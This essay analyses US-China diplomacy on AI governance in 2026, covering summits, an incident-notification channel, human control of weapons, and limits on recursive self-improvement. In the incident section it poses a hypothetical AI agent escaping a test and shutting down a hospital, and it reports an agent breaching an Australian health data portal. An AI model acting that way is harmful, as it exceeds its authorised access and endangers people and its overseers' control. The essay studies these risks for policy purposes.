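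In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who will report regularly on AI's risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel can't prescribe policy, and neither body covers military AI. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach. The panel may still be useful in the way the UN's climate panel has been, by giving governments a description of the problem that they can't easily dismiss as a rival's propaganda. But the climate panel's history also shows that governments can agree on a description for a long time without acting on it.

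### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two critical states, have made more progress in talks with each other than in these large meetings. According to Fudan University, the talks date to November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco to start a government dialogue on AI. Their teams met in Geneva in May 2024.

The 2024 talks between the U.S. and China went badly at first. Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says in the article that the Chinese "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. But in Peru that November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear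 weapons, and both governments included this in their records of the meeting.

The article describes the accord as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but the leaders' affirmation covered only the decision to use the weapons. Either country could still let AI analyse the radar and satellite data a president would use to judge whether an attack has begun, and a false alarm could lead a human to make a catastrophic decision.

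Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*, the 2024 understanding led to little further cooperation before Trump went to Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said after the visit that the two leaders had agreed to talk about AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed this on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

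The first session took place in September during trade talks in the United States, China's commerce ministry announced (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trade officials therefore ran it while also negotiating tariffs. This gives each side something to bargain with, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could also stop the AI talks.

Xi visited Washington later that month, and each government then published its own list of results. On AI, the lists nearly match. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same two results but calls the technology AI. The two governments' accounts differed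 even on the new name. The White House said that both sides had agreed to it, but ABC Color's *Canciller chino ve en la visita de Xi a Washington* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesman said only that Beijing respected the American choice.

The Chinese and US militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to China's list of summit outcomes in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). CBS News judged in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit brought no major breakthrough, although analysts valued the working groups it created.

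Trump announced "joint guardrails" at a press conference the day after the November meeting in Shenzhen, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he wouldn't accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he said at the press conference that "whoever wins SI wins". If he believes that, he has little reason to agree to anything that might lose him the lead.

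Bessent's claim about military decisions is more specific, but he gave two versions of it in one interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human being. The second version would let a drone choose a target by itself once a general had launched the operation, which the first would rule out. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement.

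China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. That is compatible with what Trump and Bessent said, and Beijing had already confirmed another of Bessent's accounts in May. Bessent may well be right about November too, but nobody can hold China to a promise that only an American official has described.

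| Subject | American side | Chinese side | State of things in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | In writing, 2024 | In writing, 2024 | No way to check it |
| Dialogue on AI | In writing | In writing | One session, in September; no sign of the round due in November |
| Channel for AI incidents | In writing | In writing | No agreed triggers; unclear whether it exists |
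| Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent's word | Only a general line on human control | No text |
| Joint guardrails | Trump's word | Only a general line on coordination | No content |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's expectation before the summit | Not in Xinhua's account of the summit | Not known to have begun |

Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which draws on the South China Morning Post. The two governments may have met quietly. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy toward China in Biden's White House, said at a panel held by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that September's modest results might already be near the limit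 of what the relationship allows. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which he thinks makes any cooperation harder.

### Beijing's own case

Chinese officials talk about losing control of AI more readily than Trump does. Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Dalian in June 2026 that there could be "serious consequences" if governance didn't keep up with the technology, as ARY News' *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026) reports. He wanted governance to move faster but didn't suggest slowing AI down.

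Xi gave the fullest statement of the Chinese position at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. He asked how people should live with thinking machines, how they can stay secure when algorithms take part in decisions, how rules can keep up with ethical problems, and how everyone can benefit while the gap between countries widens. In an interview with Lin and Chen in *From digital to embodied intelligence*, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, summarises Xi's answers as openness and innovation, secure and controllable AI, respect between civilisations, and better global governance, none of which involves limiting the speed of AI development.

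China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization at the same conference, with 29 founding members. Beijing Review's *Adapting to Change, Acting by Circumstances* (2026) presents it as a core platform for governing AI worldwide. The state-run magazine also lists what China will give developing countries over five years, including 5,000 places in training courses and seminars, AI centres run with regional bodies such as the African Union, and weather-warning systems. These are good reasons for a poorer country to join. Finnemore and Sikkink expect a cascade when a third of all states have adopted a norm, and 29 is less than half that number, but the organisation is young and has more to offer than a summit declaration.

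Beijing Review adds that China opposes using national security as a blanket excuse to refuse cooperation, and opposes one country gaining security at others' expense. This is almost certainly aimed at American chip controls. Both governments say they want relations based on "fairness", which Foreign Minister Wang Yi defined after the September summit partly as not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage" (Global Times, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-US relationship*). Bessent's position that the United States must stay ahead conflicts with his definition, even though both governments endorse the word.

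When Amodei called for pacing in September, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that spreading fear, confrontation and destructive competition would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Haber.ba's *Nova velika bitka SAD-a i Kine*, a Bosnian report. That same week, Beijing published the third version of its AI safety framework, which adds AI agents, the cyber risks of the most advanced models, and recursive self-improvement. Trump also dismissed as a hoax that week the idea that AI might destroy humanity. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told the site that Amodei and the Chinese government have more in common than people assume.

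In December, two senior Chinese advisers answered the essays by Amodei and OpenAI at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen put development first but accepted restrictions on systems that can rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with an interest in the outcome. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules haven't stopped innovation, and said companies should be required to report incidents.

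The aviation comparison supports his case for reporting better than his case against slowing down. Regulators ground an aircraft type after unexplained crashes and decide when it may fly again, so aviation does sometimes stop when evidence is missing. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, warned that waiting for evidence might not work for AI because the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when one will cross the limits they have set.

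Gao and Gong advise the state but don't speak for it. Their remarks still agree closely with the official texts in supporting human control and opposing a slowdown of AI as such. Beijing would therefore probably reject an American request for a slower pace, but an American negotiator could quote Chinese documents when asking for limits on uncontrollable systems.

### Is pacing a form of containment?

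Many people in China believe that Americans want to slow AI down to keep China behind. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the technology research firm Omdia, told Haber.ba that Beijing sees the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American lead and is certainly not ready to slow down on terms set by American companies. Asia Times (2026) reported that even before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators were saying that Washington wanted to talk about AI because it feared losing, and that it would tighten its controls whatever happened.

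The suspicion has a reasonable basis. Amodei's plan for pacing includes tighter chip controls to enlarge the American lead. Qian adds in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that speeding up American AI, including through recursive self-improvement, is another obvious way to enlarge it. Trying to get further ahead before slowing down could therefore cause the acceleration it is meant to prevent, and to Beijing it would look the same as racing. The Straits Times reported that on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The newspaper's *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* says China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week.

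But the charge of containment only partly explains the American proposals. The United States could contain China more easily by keeping the chip controls and letting its own companies run at full speed than by slowing them down. Amodei's rules would bind American companies first, and many Americans reject them because they fear China would gain. Plan A would have both countries advance together under the same limit and end in a tie, which gives up the American lead altogether, so the charge fits it much less well than it fits a pause that freezes the present ranking.

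Washington could test Beijing's objection by offering to relax some chip controls in exchange for inspected limits on both countries. If Beijing still refused, its complaint about containment would look more like an excuse. Washington hasn't made that offer, and until it does, Chinese officials can reasonably doubt that restraint is meant for both sides.

Western critics make the opposite charge, that Beijing wants to write the rules while its companies catch up. They can point to an organisation that China founded and presents as central to AI governance, to its diplomatic offers of free training and open models, and to speeches that call for governance but never for a limit that would delay a Chinese laboratory. The Party's editors have described AI as a contest for the commanding heights. On this view, talks give Beijing time and status without requiring concessions, so McGuire, in *How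 Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, would combine narrowly targeted talks with maximum pressure.

That charge is also partly true. A country that is behind favours rules about access because they help it catch up, just as the leader favours rules that keep everyone where they are. But most rising powers write rules while catching up, and doing so isn't evidence of bad faith about safety. China's domestic rules have sometimes set its own companies back considerably. In 2023, regulators delayed some new model releases by three to six months while they wrote rules for chatbots, according to Matt Sheehan in ChinaTalk. The critics have a stronger case when they say that none of Beijing's international proposals would require it to stop anything.

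If each government thinks the other's favourite norm is a trick to gain an advantage, a norm will last only if it has little effect on their relative positions, or if each would want to follow it anyway.

### Which norms can do without trust?

Suppose a government learned that its rival was breaking a norm. It might keep the norm regardless, because breaking it would hurt its own people. It might keep the norm only as long as the rival did, and then it would need some way to check. Or it might want to break the norm even while the rival was keeping it, in which case only inspection and a credible response could hold it back. By this standard the proposals of 2026 differ greatly:

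| Norm | Why keep it even if the rival doesn't | Why break it | Likely effect of a rival's open push for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents that cross borders | A warning prevents a mistaken retaliation | Embarrassment; secrets | Makes the norm more useful |
| Testing before release | Protects the country's own networks and politics | Delay | Small |
| Human control of nuclear launch | No leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war | Faster response to a surprise attack | Small, unless weapons get much faster |
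| Human control of other weapons | Fewer accidents and attacks on a state's own forces | Speed in battle | Weakens it |
| No systems that rewrite their own goals unsupervised | They endanger their builder | Possible gains in ability | Weakens it, but fear may preserve it |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Only great fear of losing control | Possibly a decisive lead | Destroys it without verification |
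| Limit on the overall pace | Only great fear of losing control | Market share and military advantage | Destroys it without verification |

The norm of notifying other countries about AI incidents has the best prospects of surviving. Suppose an AI agent escapes during an American company's test and shuts down a hospital in Shanghai. If the US government says nothing, Chinese officials may conclude that the United States has attacked them. A quick warning therefore protects the country that gives it, even if its rival has never given one.

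The experts who spoke to VOA differ on which incidents should be reported. Paul Triolo suggests reporting whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, separates research accidents from deliberate attacks and thinks both leaders should be told quickly about anything involving nuclear command. Triolo's threshold would produce many more reports, some of them trivial, but Chan's might not be met until after the harm had occurred.

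A government has little reason to report an AI accident that stayed inside a laboratory. Nobody abroad would notice it, and the report might reveal what the laboratory was building. A norm of reporting accidents to other countries is therefore likely to cover incidents that spill across borders and miss the near-accidents safety researchers most want to know about. Domestic law could fill some of the gap. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and Gong wants China to make reporting compulsory too.

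The governments could also refuse to answer. After American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has tended to treat such calls as a favour it can withdraw when relations are bad, which is when a warning about a runaway AI system would matter most. Weekly calls between technical staff about minor incidents would probably be more reliable than a line that ministers use only in a crisis.

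Testing before release can survive because the Chinese and US governments both already want it at home. Sheehan says that Chinese developers must run a large set of tests and submit the results, and that most of this work concerns political and social content. The informal US approval system grew out of fear of hacking. Both governments could therefore support "testing" but check for different things, and a Chinese model that passed every test in Beijing might still help a criminal hack a bank.

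Neither government wants terrorists to get help with a virus or gangs to attack its power grid, so they have some common ground. Bessent's plan to exchange methods would be most useful in these areas, but it would have limits because a thorough test of hacking ability can reveal which weaknesses the tester knows about. The norm survives a race partly because it doesn't restrict research.

Human control of nuclear weapons requires almost no trust between rivals, because a leader who let software decide on a launch would give away his own power and risk a war by mistake. The reason to break the norm would be fear that a surprise attack could destroy the leadership before anyone could order a response. This fear led the Soviet Union to build a partly automated system, known in the West as Dead Hand, though it is thought to have left the final step to people. The norm would weaken if AI made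 a disarming attack more plausible.

Human control is much less secure for other weapons, because the American and Chinese armed forces are both preparing for battles in which waiting for a person to decide might mean losing. At a conference on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration on human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, but neither the United States nor China did. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does. Frudd reports that in September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

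A state can also comply with the wording of this norm without keeping people in control. Liao fears that commanders under pressure would come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour, with 18 seconds for each, is involved in every decision but controls very few of them. A foreign government couldn't tell the difference, because the same drone can fly with or without a person in charge. Leaders would find the promise Bessent described easiest to keep when deciding whether to start a war, because they want to make that choice themselves, and hardest to keep once the war has begun.

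The two proposed limits on recursive self-improvement have quite different chances of holding. One is a rule against systems that change their own goals without supervision. Gao supports it, it appears close to the concerns of the new Chinese framework, and it overlaps with what Amodei and OpenAI want. Such a system threatens its builder first, so a state that understood this might refuse to build one even if a rival was trying.

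A limit on the speed of AI research is harder to maintain than a rule that keeps people in charge. The participants in Hong Kong agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement, and companies in both countries say they want more of it. A laboratory can keep people in charge and still let AI do most of its research, which would satisfy Gao's rule but break Amodei's waiting period. This work happens on ordinary computers inside companies, so a rival would struggle to tell a 60-day wait from a six-day one. If either government thinks the gain might be decisive, it will want to break the rule even if its rival obeys.

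A general limit on the pace of AI research has the same weakness and would restrict more of the economy. At the end of 2026, neither government supports one. Calling such a limit a norm would add little, because it could hold only through checks and responses to violations like those in arms-control treaties, or if both governments became frightened enough to slow down without them.

Norms that survive without trust therefore mostly do not restrict the race itself, but they can still affect it indirectly. A working incident channel would give each government regular evidence of what goes wrong in the other's laboratories, and common tests would give them a shared measure of danger. Both could make each country more confident of the other's restraint and more afraid of a catastrophe, which in a stag hunt favours holding back. But a government that learns how capable its rival's systems have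 become may instead decide to speed up.

### What other countries can do

Other governments can't make a limit on the pace of AI research work while the two leading powers ignore it, but some control things those powers need. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory that goes with them. Together, the three governments could slow both powers. They almost certainly won't, because Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence and all three earn a great deal from the trade. They are more likely to support an agreement that the two powers have already made, by helping to count chips at the factory.

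The European Union can set conditions for selling in its market. Under its AI Act, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, and the developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. American and Chinese companies that want European customers have to comply, whatever their own governments think. The law doesn't cap training, and a company can avoid much of it by keeping its best model out of Europe or using it only internally. But other countries can copy the law's tested definitions.

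Countries that have suffered an AI incident also have a claim to be notified of such incidents. Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A channel linking only the United States and China would not help Australia. Governments in this position could demand notice of incidents as a condition of market access and share what they learn with one another. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, has drafted a common format for reporting AI incidents. If enough countries used it, American and Chinese officials could adopt its terms and avoid a long argument about definitions.

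Small states can also try to avoid taking sides between rival groups of countries. A country can send people to Chinese training programs, use American models and support the UN panel at the same time, and many will. That makes it harder for either power to build a bloc around its preferred rules. It also makes it hard for these countries to demand restraint from the governments whose technology and money they want.

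A ban on superintelligence among other countries would not stop the United States or China, but it would matter if the two ever agreed to pause. Scher and colleagues expect an agreement between only those two to last perhaps a couple of years before another developer caught up. If France, India, Japan and the Gulf states had already accepted the same limits and let inspectors count their chips, catching up would take longer, and the United States and China would have one less reason to refuse a pause.
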